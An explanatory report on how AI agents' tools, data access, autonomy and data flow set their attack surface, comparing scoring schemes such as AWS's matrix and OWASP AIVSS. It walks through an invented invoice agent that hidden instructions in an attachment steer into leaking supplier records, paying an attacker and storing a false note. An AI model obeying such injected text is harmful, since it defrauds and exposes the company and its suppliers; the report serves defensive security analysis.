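# Tools, data access, autonomy and data flow: how design choices set the attack surface of AI agents

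## AI agents, their attack surface and the four design dimensions

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, an agent takes actions such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, running a command or scheduling a payment, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Attackers are interested in agents because they work with their owners' permissions, while much of what they read comes from strangers.

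How much harm an attacker can do through an AI agent depends heavily on four choices its builders make: which tools the agent has, what data it can reach, how much it may do without human approval, and where information can flow through it.

### The agent loop

The language model in an agent only produces text, and a program around it, called a harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. A tool is a function that the model can call to read from or act on something outside itself. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, and generates more tokens. Its output is either a final answer or a request to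 call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the output requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation of its toolkit for building agents. A user names a file of code and asks for a fix to its failing tests. On the first pass, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it opens the named file and its test file. On the third, it edits one of the two files and runs the tests again, and on the fourth it reports success. The user specified none of these steps; the model chose each one using the results of earlier steps. Larger agents sometimes split this work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu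 and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planners, which break a task into steps, from actors, which carry the steps out. In simple agents, a single model does both.

A model's context window is the text it receives as input when it produces its next output. A session is one run that begins with a fresh context window. During a session, instructions, tool descriptions, earlier tool calls and their results all accumulate in the window. The harness replaces older material with a summary only when space runs short. A sentence from a web page that the agent opened at step two is therefore usually still in the context window at step nine, when the agent may be about to send an email.

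The harness executes the calls, so a rule in the harness can refuse a call regardless of what the model has produced. The model then receives a rejection message and typically tries another way. An instruction in the prompt, however, is only more text for the model, which may ignore it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the attack that exploits this arrangement. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to the user, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page from the browser's sidebar. It also described a case that was hypothetical at the time, in which a personal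 assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and emails it out.

Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so it has no place to separate commands from data.

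Developers use markers to label each part of the prompt as system instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. They intend the model to use tool output as information and never to follow it as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether these markers control how a model processes text internally. The researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, processed by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. They still scored 85%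 when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, so the style of the passages had more influence than their label.

The same measurement of role confusion predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Many injections fail. In another test by Ye and colleagues, most models ignored a standard injection at least 98% of the time. But the researchers attribute such refusals largely to models having learned known attack patterns, and that kind of resistance is brittle against attacks that look new.

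### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

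Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. He could find no faulty line of code. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would use the user's token to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, and the user could not supply a token for a file they were not allowed to write to.

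An agent that reads a stranger's email is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds its owner's permissions but the stranger supplies part of the text it bases its next action on. David C sees one important difference: programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A designer should therefore assume that an injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a model may comply with a given injection only once in fifty attempts, while Hardy's compiler would have made the same mistake every time. But an attacker can send fifty emails, so even that rate is high for a payment system.

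### From methods, channels and data to tools

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in, get something out or make the system act. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) turned this informal idea into a metric by counting three kinds of resources an attacker can use. Methods are the functions through which data enters or leaves the system. Channels are connections to the system, such as network sockets. Data items are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that an attacker can write and the system later reads, or that the system writes and an attacker can later read.

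A plain count would mislead, because a function that runs with administrator rights offers an attacker more than one that does not. Each resource therefore counts by a ratio, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must spend to use it. With $M$, $C$ and $I$ for the sets of methods, channels and data items, and $der$ for the ratio, the measurement is

$$\Big\langle \sum_{m \in M} der_m(m),\; \sum_{c \in C} der_c(c),\; \sum_{d \in I} der_d(d) \Big\rangle$$

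Manadhata and colleagues estimate potential damage from a method's privileges, a channel's protocol and a data item's type. They estimate an attacker's effort from the access rights the attacker must first acquire. They keep separate totals for methods, channels and data, and use them to compare similar systems, such as two mail servers. The totals do not measure how many bugs the code contains.

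When a language model chooses which methods to call, the effort term changes first. Suppose an assessor scores damage and effort from 1 to 5, and the payment function of an accounting system scores 5 for damage. An outsider needs an employee's login to use it, which scores 5 for effort, so the damage-to-effort ratio is 1. If an agent that reads email can call the same function, the outsider needs only the address of a mailbox. Effort drops to 1 and the ratio rises to 5, although the payment function is unchanged. A model that resists most injections raises the effort again, but a table of access rights won't show by how much.

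The routes data can take through the system also change. In a mail server, the source code determines which functions can pass data to which others, so an analyst can map the calls. In a simple agent, anything in the context window can influence any later call, so an attacker could use any tool that reads to reach any tool that acts. Data types also no longer indicate how much damage an input can do. The 2007 metric distinguishes a file from a Windows registry entry because only the file can contain executable code, but a postal address field can carry instructions to a language model just as a web page can. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore advises treating the model as an untrusted code generator whose output the surrounding software must validate before executing it.

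Some researchers have started to adapt the measurement. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step as the number of medium- or high-risk tools visible to the model. A second version adds up risk penalties instead, because a plain count gives a tool that transfers funds the same weight as one that updates a calendar event. Measuring at each step captures changes in the surface, which the older metric did not need to do. But both versions cover only tools, and leave out the stored data and the connections through which an attacker's text arrives.

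### Four dimensions, and other ways to cut

The four design choices can be defined as follows.

- *Tool integration* is which tools an agent can call, who wrote them, and whether they only read or also change things. Kim and colleagues call the two types retrieval tools and execution tools.
- *Access sensitivity* is how much harm would follow if someone leaked or altered the data and credentials that the agent can reach.
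- *Autonomy* is how much the agent can decide and complete before a person or another independent check decides.
- *Data flow* is the set of routes by which content entering the agent can influence its actions or leave it. A source is a place where data enters. A sink is an action through which data leaves or has an effect.

Tool integration corresponds roughly to the methods in the 2007 metric, access sensitivity corresponds to part of the damage potential, and data flow corresponds to the channels and stored data items. Autonomy has no direct counterpart in the metric.

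Other papers divide the space differently. Kim and colleagues use seven dimensions, including memory and the user interface. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) divides an agent into model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails. Dehghantanha sorts entry points by the stage of processing at which they occur. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks into eight classes by causal mechanism. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classifies attacks by entry point and finds that research attention is uneven. Of 74 papers, 24 concern the responses that tools return, 17 concern retrieved documents and only 5 concern messages between agents. Classifying attacks helps researchers see what is missing from the literature. The four dimensions have a narrower use, which is to describe what a builder can set. They leave out the model's own resistance to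 manipulation, which is mostly determined by the builder's choice of model.

In principle, a builder can set tool reach, data reach and autonomy separately. In Anthropic's toolkit, one setting blocks particular tools and another determines how much the agent asks before using the rest, so two agents with identical tools can have very different levels of autonomy. In practice, the settings often move together. Kim and colleagues call their dimensions conceptually orthogonal but note that implementation can make them depend on each other. A command line is one tool, but it gives the agent access to every file its account can open. An email tool adds a new way for data to leave. When a company gives an agent a bigger job, it also tends to add tools, data and autonomy at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which addition mattered when comparing the agent with a more limited one.

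### The invoice agent

The four dimensions are easier to compare using a single invented example, an invoice agent in the accounts department of a medium-sized company. Each morning the agent starts a fresh session, reads the invoices that suppliers have emailed, checks them against the company's records, and pays or queries them.

| Tool | What it does | Whose text can come in | What can go out or change |
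|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Opens messages and attachments in the invoice mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing |
| Search the web | Sends a query and reads the pages found | Anyone with a website | The wording of the query |
| Read vendor records | Looks up suppliers' contact details, account numbers and prices | Employees, who copy some of it from suppliers | Nothing |
| Read bank records | Looks up the company's balances and past payments | The bank, and anyone who writes a payment reference | Nothing |
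| Send email | Writes to any address | None | Any text in the context window |
| Schedule payment | Takes an account number, an amount and a date | None | Money |
| Keep notes | Saves text and loads it at the start of each session | The agent itself, on earlier days | Text that reaches later sessions |

The agent can schedule payments of up to 1,000 euros without approval, but an employee must approve larger ones. The limit applies to each payment separately, and no other action needs approval. The payment tool accepts any account number the model supplies. Five of the tools can bring in text and four have effects outside the session, which gives twenty combinations of source and sink.

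Suppose an attacker poses as a known supplier and sends an invoice for 940 euros. The attachment contains a passage, invisible to a human reader, written like a message from the accounts department. According to the passage, the supplier has a new bank account, and an outside auditor needs a list of all suppliers with their open balances. When the agent opens the attachment, the harness places the passage in the context window next to the company's own instructions. If the model follows it, the agent looks up the vendor and bank records, as it would for any invoice. It then emails the list to the "auditor", schedules a payment of 940 euros to the new account, and saves a note that the supplier's account number has changed.

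The next morning, the email is no longer in the context window, but the agent loads the note with the others. When the real supplier sends an invoice for 600 euros, the agent pays the attacker again. Truong-Le and colleagues describe it as a recurring property of attacks on agents that the text takes effect some time after the attacker inserts it, perhaps in a different component.

Each dimension affected the outcome. Without the payment tool, the company would have lost data but no money. Under least privilege, a rule security engineers apply to ordinary programs, the agent could have opened only the records of the supplier whose invoice it was handling, and the list would have had one entry. A lower approval limit would have put the payment in front of an employee, who might well have approved it because the invoice looked normal and the supplier was familiar. The existing limit would have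 stopped a single fraudulent payment of 5,400 euros but not six of 900. The data flow let text from a stranger's attachment determine an account number. A rule that account numbers may come only from the vendor records, a simple form of information-flow control, would have blocked both payments but had no effect on the list.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) scores the risk in a similar case. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, handles customer support email for a small booking platform, and a malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to obtain other customers' records. The attacker must both manipulate the model and get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues estimate the likelihood of the easiest path to each objective, then combine the lower of the two likelihoods with the impact. With default settings the risk scores 9, which they label very high.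 Running the agent's commands in a container without network access leaves the score at 9, because the tool that sends messages runs outside the container and the user's chat program automatically fetches images, whose web addresses can carry data. Limiting email to a list of permitted recipients and filtering links in the agent's replies lowers the score to 3. The likelihood of a successful injection stays high under every configuration, since the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

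These scores come from expert judgement, not trial attacks, so the order of the results is more reliable than the numbers. The order still shows that a sensible precaution achieved nothing as long as other exits stayed open.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. In another of their scenarios, a developer makes a routine request and the model corrupts customers' bookings by writing a database command without the condition that limits it to certain records. The invoice agent could likewise misread a decimal point and pay 900 euros on a bill for 9. An assessment limited to hostile text would miss such errors and underestimate the agent's blast radius, which is the harm a manipulated or mistaken agent can still do within all enforced limits.

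Security specialists would disagree about what to change first in the invoice agent. Some would remove the payment tool or limit the agent's access to records, others would require more approvals or control where a stranger's text can go, and still others would look for a model that is harder to fool. Their disagreement raises the question of which of these choices makes agents in general unsafe, and how an assessor should weigh them.

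## Rating each dimension on a scale

To find the invoice agent's weak points, an assessor can rate it on each dimension separately. The idea is that exposure grows along every dimension, because an agent that reads, remembers and does more gives an attacker more openings and more to gain. The resulting profile shows where the agent needs stronger controls. Kim and colleagues produce only this profile. Other methods combine the ratings into a single grade or number, which suits a company with fifty agents to rank but is much harder to justify.

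### Seven dimensions, three levels each

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agent security and described agents using seven dimensions. Each dimension is a spectrum from least to most flexible, and they marked three representative levels on it. The last column of the table shows the invoice agent's ratings.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No external data | Predefined external data | Any external data | 3: anyone can email it |
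| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Predefined sensitive data | Any sensitive data | 2: vendor and bank records |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | Developer sets the steps | Model chooses the steps | 3: model chooses |
| Action | Replies only | Also retrieves information | Also changes things | 3: pays and sends email |
| Memory | None | Within a session | Across sessions | 3: keeps notes |
| Tool | None | Known tools | Any tools | 2: seven known tools |
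| User interface | Text only | Image previews | Interactive web elements | 1: if approval requests are plain text |

The name "input trust" can mislead, since a higher level means less trustworthy input.

The dimensions matter at different stages of an attack. Input trust, memory and tool determine how many entry points an attacker has. An agent that reads external data can pick up injected instructions, persistent memory can store them, and a tool from an outside supplier may contain them from the start.

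Workflow determines how much damage the model's own failures can do. Kim and colleagues list three such failures: following the wrong instructions, letting data flow from any input to any output, and acting on invented information. For example, models that write code often invent names of software packages, so attackers already publish malicious packages under those names and wait for an agent to install one.

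Access sensitivity, action and user interface determine how much harm an attacker can do by leaking data, making unauthorised changes or running up costs. The interface matters because it can carry an attack to the user. For example, AutoGPT, an open-source agent, used to print web pages to the user's terminal unfiltered, so a page could include control codes that hid the agent's commands from the user or tricked the user into approving one.

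The fake invoice from the previous section passes through all three stages. It enters by email, the model follows it, and the company loses money and data. Kim and colleagues describe this as a cascade in which each stage amplifies the next.

They also list the risks that each type of defence covers, so an assessor can go from a high rating to a risk and then to a control. For example, the invoice agent's workflow rating of 3 points to the risk of unconstrained data flow. One defence against that risk is privilege separation, which keeps the part of the agent that plans tool calls apart from the part that reads untrusted text.

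Developers already match some controls to exposure in this way. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, three for writing code and three for using the web. The coding agents mostly work in folders the user trusts, and their developers focus on restricting actions. The web agents read pages from anywhere, so their developers filter what comes in and hide passwords from the model. But none of the six tracks how untrusted data influences tool calls.

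The seven dimensions fit into the four that this report uses. Tool and action together make up tool integration, and access sensitivity keeps its name. Input trust, memory and user interface describe parts of data flow. Workflow covers the half of autonomy that concerns who decides the steps. The other half, who approves them, has no rating because Kim and colleagues class human approval as a defence. Requiring an employee to approve every payment would therefore not change any of the invoice agent's seven ratings.

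Three levels are also coarse. An agent that can email anyone and an agent that can email only its owner both rate 3 for action. A list of permitted recipients, which helped lower the risk in Van hamme and colleagues' booking-platform case, would not change the action rating. The mapping from dimensions to risks is based on a classification of published attacks, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether agents at level 3 suffer more harm than agents at level 2.

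### A ladder and a grid

In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts agents into four ordered scopes instead of giving each one a profile. AWS illustrates the scopes with an assistant that arranges meetings.

- In Scope 1, "no agency", the assistant searches two calendars for free times and reports them. A person books the meeting.
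- In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the assistant proposes a time and sends the invitation only after the user approves.
- In Scope 3, "supervised agency", the user still makes the request, but the assistant books the best slot without asking.
- In Scope 4, "full agency", nobody makes a request. The assistant learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and books it.

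For each scope, AWS lists controls in six areas, including identity, stored data and logging. The controls become stricter with each scope. In Scope 1, the company keeps local activity logs. Scope 2 adds a record of each human approval, Scope 3 adds a record of the model's reasoning, and Scope 4 adds continuous analysis of behaviour patterns.

AWS defines agency as the range of actions a system may take, and autonomy as the degree to which it decides and acts without human intervention. It notes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. However, its table always puts both at the same level (none, limited, high or full), so it covers only four of the sixteen possible combinations.

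The invoice agent doesn't fit any scope well. It starts by itself each morning, as in Scope 4. It pays small invoices without approval, as in Scope 3, and large ones with approval, as in Scope 2. A cautious assessor would choose Scope 4, but its list includes controls for things the agent never does, such as coordinating many other agents.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang (2025) objects that a single scale combines what an agent can do to data with how freely it acts. An unattended read-only agent could harvest personal data for months, while an agent that needs approval for every change could still corrupt a database if the approver misses a bad one. These risks need different controls. Huang also rejects the label "no agency" for read-only agents, because they choose which sources to query and how to combine the results.

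Huang's replacement is a grid with two axes, and the risk score is the product of an agent's scores on them. The first axis is the data operation, where read-only scores 1, write-only 2, and read and write 3. The second is what AWS calls autonomy and Huang calls "agency level". An agent scores 1 if people decide nearly everything, 2 if they approve only high-risk operations, and 3 if they review its actions afterwards.

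| | Low autonomy (1) | Medium autonomy (2) | High autonomy (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Scores of 1 and 2 require standard controls, and scores of 3 and 4 require enhanced monitoring. A score of 6 requires approval from the organisation's leadership. A score of 9 also requires continuous validation and a second AI system to monitor the agent.

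The invoice agent rates 3 for being able to read and write, and 2 for autonomy because people approve only its larger payments, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. An assessor who found that nearly all invoices are below 1,000 euros might rate its autonomy as high, which would raise the score to 9.

The grid is clearly better than the ladder for planning. Huang advises companies to start every agent with read-only access and low autonomy, and never to raise both at once. A company that follows this advice can tell which change caused a new problem.

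The boundary between reading and writing is less clear in practice than in the grid. Web search counts as reading, but the invoice agent could disclose a bank balance by including it in a query. Huang's example of a write-only agent, which manages server configurations, also reads configuration files. Huang classes it as write-only because it doesn't need to read sensitive application data, so the rating partly depends on data sensitivity, which this axis isn't supposed to measure.

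In other cases the score leaves out how sensitive the data is. Suppose one agent reads published bus timetables unattended and lists the changes, and another reads a hospital's medical records unattended and lists patients due for a check-up. Both have read-only access and high autonomy, so each scores 1 × 3 = 3. A leak from the timetable agent would harm nobody, while a leak from the hospital agent could expose thousands of diagnoses.

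Huang lists data sensitivity among the "use case factors" that a company should consider when it chooses a scope, along with regulation and the importance of the connected systems. But the article has no rule for how these factors change the score. Similarly, AWS's overview page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, recommends stronger memory protection for more sensitive data, but sensitivity doesn't affect an agent's scope.

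### Likelihood, impact and reversibility

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. It includes data sensitivity in its main list of risk factors and uses no score. It, too, separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. The range of possible actions, which IMDA calls the action-space, depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

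This definition of autonomy can understate security risk. An agent whose instructions contain a detailed procedure counts as less autonomous than one that uses its own judgement. The procedure may well reduce ordinary mistakes, but if it exists only as text in the prompt, an injection can override it, and the agent's blast radius is as large as before. IMDA recognises this problem in its discussion of human approval, where it prefers system-enforced controls to instructions in the prompt.

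The framework treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Five factors affect impact: how much error the task tolerates, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and how easily someone can reverse them. The invoice agent's potential impact is high on most of these. IMDA gives executing financial transactions as an example of a task that tolerates little error. The agent reads bank records and, because its memory is persistent, could also store sensitive data in its notes. Emails and payments are hard to reverse. The scope of the agent's actions is more moderate, since it has seven specific tools and cannot operate a whole computer.

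Five other factors affect likelihood: autonomy, task complexity, exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and overall system complexity. The invoice agent does better on these because its task is fairly routine and it works alone. However, its exposure to external systems is very high because it opens whatever strangers send.

IMDA counts external systems twice because they raise both the likelihood of an attack, as a source of injected text, and its impact, as a place for leaked data to go. In this report's terms, they are both source and sink. IMDA therefore recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor maps every workflow to see where untrusted data can travel. It also treats reversibility as a separate dimension, which Kim and colleagues, AWS and Huang do not.

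Dayos, a business automation software company in IMDA's guidance, did turn such factors into levels when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. It rated each type of request, rather than the agent as a whole, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. In one tier, with about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer, subject to later audits. In the next tier, with 30% of requests, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

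These tiers work better for rating mistakes than for rating attacks. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which is reasonable when the agent has reset the wrong password. But if an attacker obtains a reset, changing the password again does not undo the exposure of anything the attacker has already read.

Rating tasks separately is still an improvement over giving the whole invoice agent a single rating. It would let the company put payments to an account number already in the vendor records in a lower tier than payments to a new one.

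### Ten factors and a formula

The most elaborate attempt to rate agents numerically is AIVSS, a scoring system from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. In *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, Huang, who chairs the project, dates the release of version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

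AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time. It starts from the vulnerability's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard rating of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP calls these features amplification factors because it reasons that a flaw does more damage in a system that can plan, remember and act. The ratings below are for the invoice agent, assuming the company keeps ordinary logs.

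| Factor | What earns a full point | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Commits actions in production without human approval | 1.0: pays small invoices |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5: a limited set, but it can pay |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5: mainly invoices and records |
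| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guards | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5: logs show calls, not reasons |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 1.0: keeps notes |
| Identity | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0: one fixed account |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0: works alone |
| Self-modification | Alters its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | 0.5: its notes shape later sessions |

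Access sensitivity is not among the ten. It enters through the CVSS score, which includes the loss of confidentiality. With $B$ for the CVSS base score and $F$ for the sum of the factors, the formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \Big(B + (10 - B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\Big)\cdot M$$

The term $10 - B$ is the distance between the base score and the maximum, and the factors determine how much of that distance the agent adds. $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets $T$ to 0.97 by default because an injection is ordinary text that anyone can reuse. $M$ is 1 if existing protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. A result of 9 or more is "critical", 7 to 8.9 is "high" and 4 to 6.9 is "medium".

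For the invoice agent, the vulnerability to score is the hidden passage in the fake invoice. An outsider can exploit it over the internet without a login, and no employee has to do anything. If the assessor counts both the leaked list and the false payments as serious damage, CVSS gives a base score of 9.3. The factors add up to 6, and the default values for $T$ and $M$ are 0.97 and 1:

$$\big(9.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.97\big) \times 1 = 9.7$$

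The result is critical, which seems right, but changes to the agent barely affect the score. If an employee had to approve every payment and email, the autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 9.7 to 9.6. Even if all ten factors were zero, the score would be 9.3. An assessor could argue that required approval should also lower the base score, or that it counts as a partial protection, which would bring the result down to about 8. So where an assessor enters a safeguard in the formula affects the score more than the factor that describes it.

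For minor flaws, the factors account for most of the score. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1 and OWASP rates the assistant's tools at 0, yet the AIVSS score is 7.1, or "high". According to OWASP, such a large increase shows that the agent's design is the main source of risk, so the company should restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw. That advice is useful, but the formula also raises the score when a flaw has no impact to amplify. With the invoice agent's factors, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get an AIVSS score of 5.8.

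The formula also narrows the gap between sensitive and harmless data. With the invoice agent's factors, each point of CVSS severity raises the final score by only 0.42, so flaws with base scores of 5.3 and 8.7 would receive final scores of 8.0 and 9.5. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated high or critical, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4.

### Adding and multiplying levels

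These difficulties all arise because the levels in these methods are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no defined distances. Access to any sensitive data is worse than access to predefined sensitive data, but nobody has shown that this step is as large as the step from no sensitive data to some. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would represent three ordered levels just as well as 1, 2 and 3. If swapping one set for the other changes how two agents rank, the ranking depends on the choice of numbers rather than on knowledge of the agents.

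One of Huang's own examples fails this test. Huang compares an unattended, read-only agent that looks for fraud in a company's transactions, which scores 1 × 3 = 3, with an agent that can write but needs approval for every change, which scores 2 × 1 = 2. Huang describes the fraud agent as "inherently lower risk", although its score is higher. If the data operations counted 1, 4 and 5, the fraud agent would still score 3 but the writing agent would score 4, which would match Huang's judgement.

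If one agent rates at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, it ranks higher under any set of numbers that keeps the order of the ratings. This rule settles the ranking for 27 of the 36 pairs of cells in Huang's nine-cell grid. In the other nine pairs, one agent is higher on one axis and lower on the other, so the ranking depends on the numbers.

Safe comparisons become rare as dimensions are added. Seven dimensions with three levels each allow 2,187 different profiles, and only about 12% of the pairs among them have a fixed ranking. To rank the rest, an assessor has to weigh one dimension against another, such as deciding whether persistent memory is worse than a larger choice of tools. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by never calculating a total, but as a result they cannot rank most agents.

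Adding a dimension to a score does not solve the problem either. An assessor could multiply Huang's score by a sensitivity rating from 1 to 3. The timetable agent would then score 3 and the hospital agent 9. But an unattended agent that reads and edits public timetables would also score 9 (3 × 3 × 1), though few people would consider a wrong bus time as serious as a leaked diagnosis.

Choosing whether to add or multiply ratings means making an assumption about how risk works. If an assessor added up Kim and colleagues' levels, the timetable and hospital agents would differ by at most two points out of 21, the same difference as between a plain-text interface and an interactive one. Addition also lets a low rating on one dimension offset a high rating on another. With multiplication, the effect of each dimension depends on the others, which fits an attack that needs an entry point, a model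 that complies and something worth stealing. But then a dimension that offers an attacker nothing should rate 0, and Huang's lowest level is 1. Experiments would be needed to determine which rule is more accurate, and none of these methods is based on any.

OWASP is the most open about the problem. In a section on ordinal scales, it tells assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and to compare severity bands, not decimals. It also warns them not to average the scores of several vulnerabilities: "Averaging ordinal values produces a number that has no meaningful interpretation." The warning is correct, but it applies equally to the formula, because the term $F/10$ is the average of ten ordinal ratings.

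Severity bands help less than OWASP suggests, because a small judgement call can move a score into a different band. In the online assistant example, OWASP gives self-modification a full point because the attacker's conditioning changes the assistant's goals. Under the scoring guide, only agents that alter their tools or control flow, or that write and run code, get a full point, so half a point seems more accurate. That would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the severity from "high" to "medium".

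The best defence of these methods is that they are intended for more modest uses. AWS calls its matrix a "mental model" and elsewhere describes it as a way to help decide how strict the controls around an agent should be. Huang wants security and development teams to be able to state exactly what an agent can do and how independently it acts. OWASP calls the lowest value of $M$ provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work.

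Rough levels are good enough for these purposes. A company that rates the invoice agent will notice that anyone can write to it and that its notes persist, whatever numbers it assigns. It can also compare the agent before and after a single change. Rough levels are harder to defend when a company uses the scores to rank different agents against each other, which is a main reason to have scores. OWASP tells users to decide what to fix first by the final AIVSS ranking.

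OWASP is also working on a companion method that replaces the arithmetic with a decision tree. It adapts Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which an assessor's answers to a series of questions lead to an action. Such a tree could assign the hospital agent to strict controls as soon as the assessor answers that it reads medical records, regardless of its other ratings.

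## Limiting which tools an agent can call

One school of thought would change an agent's tools first, because a manipulated model that can only write text may mislead its reader but cannot pay anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical reason. Everything an agent does to the outside world happens through tool calls, and a call has a name and typed arguments that ordinary software can check, whereas the text a model reasons in has no such structure. Attacks that manipulate tools, their descriptions or the way agents call them are also the largest class among the 284 that Truong-Le and colleagues collected.

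### Least privilege and excessive agency

Limiting which tools an agent can call applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restates the principle as giving a component the rights its job requires and no others. This limits the damage a component can do when it fails, but doesn't prevent the failure.

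OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its list of risks for language-model applications, applies similar reasoning to agents. A system has excessive agency if unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output can lead to damaging actions, whether the cause is an injection or a fact the model invented. OWASP names excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as the root causes. In the invoice agent, web search is excessive functionality if the agent can check invoices without it. Access to every supplier's record is an excessive permission, and paying without approval may be excessive autonomy.

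OWASP's later list for agents adds a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* is more concrete and advises app developers to strictly limit the tools, keep each one minimal and specific, and require human approval for high-impact operations. Deleting a tool is the most thorough of these fixes because a deleted tool needs no permissions or approval.

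### What a tool adds

A tool can add exposure in four ways. Its results can carry injections. Its description can too, and may influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool. Its code may be malicious from the start, or its author may change it after the company has approved it, and the code may hold credentials of its own. The tool's action may also be irreversible.

An assessor has to check separately whether a tool's code and description can be trusted and whether its action is dangerous. The company's own payment tool has trustworthy code and description, but its action is dangerous. A free currency converter from an unknown developer only does arithmetic, but its description would be in the context window alongside the company's instructions.

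Tools also differ in what they let the model specify. Some tools read, some write, and execute tools run whatever command or code the model supplies.

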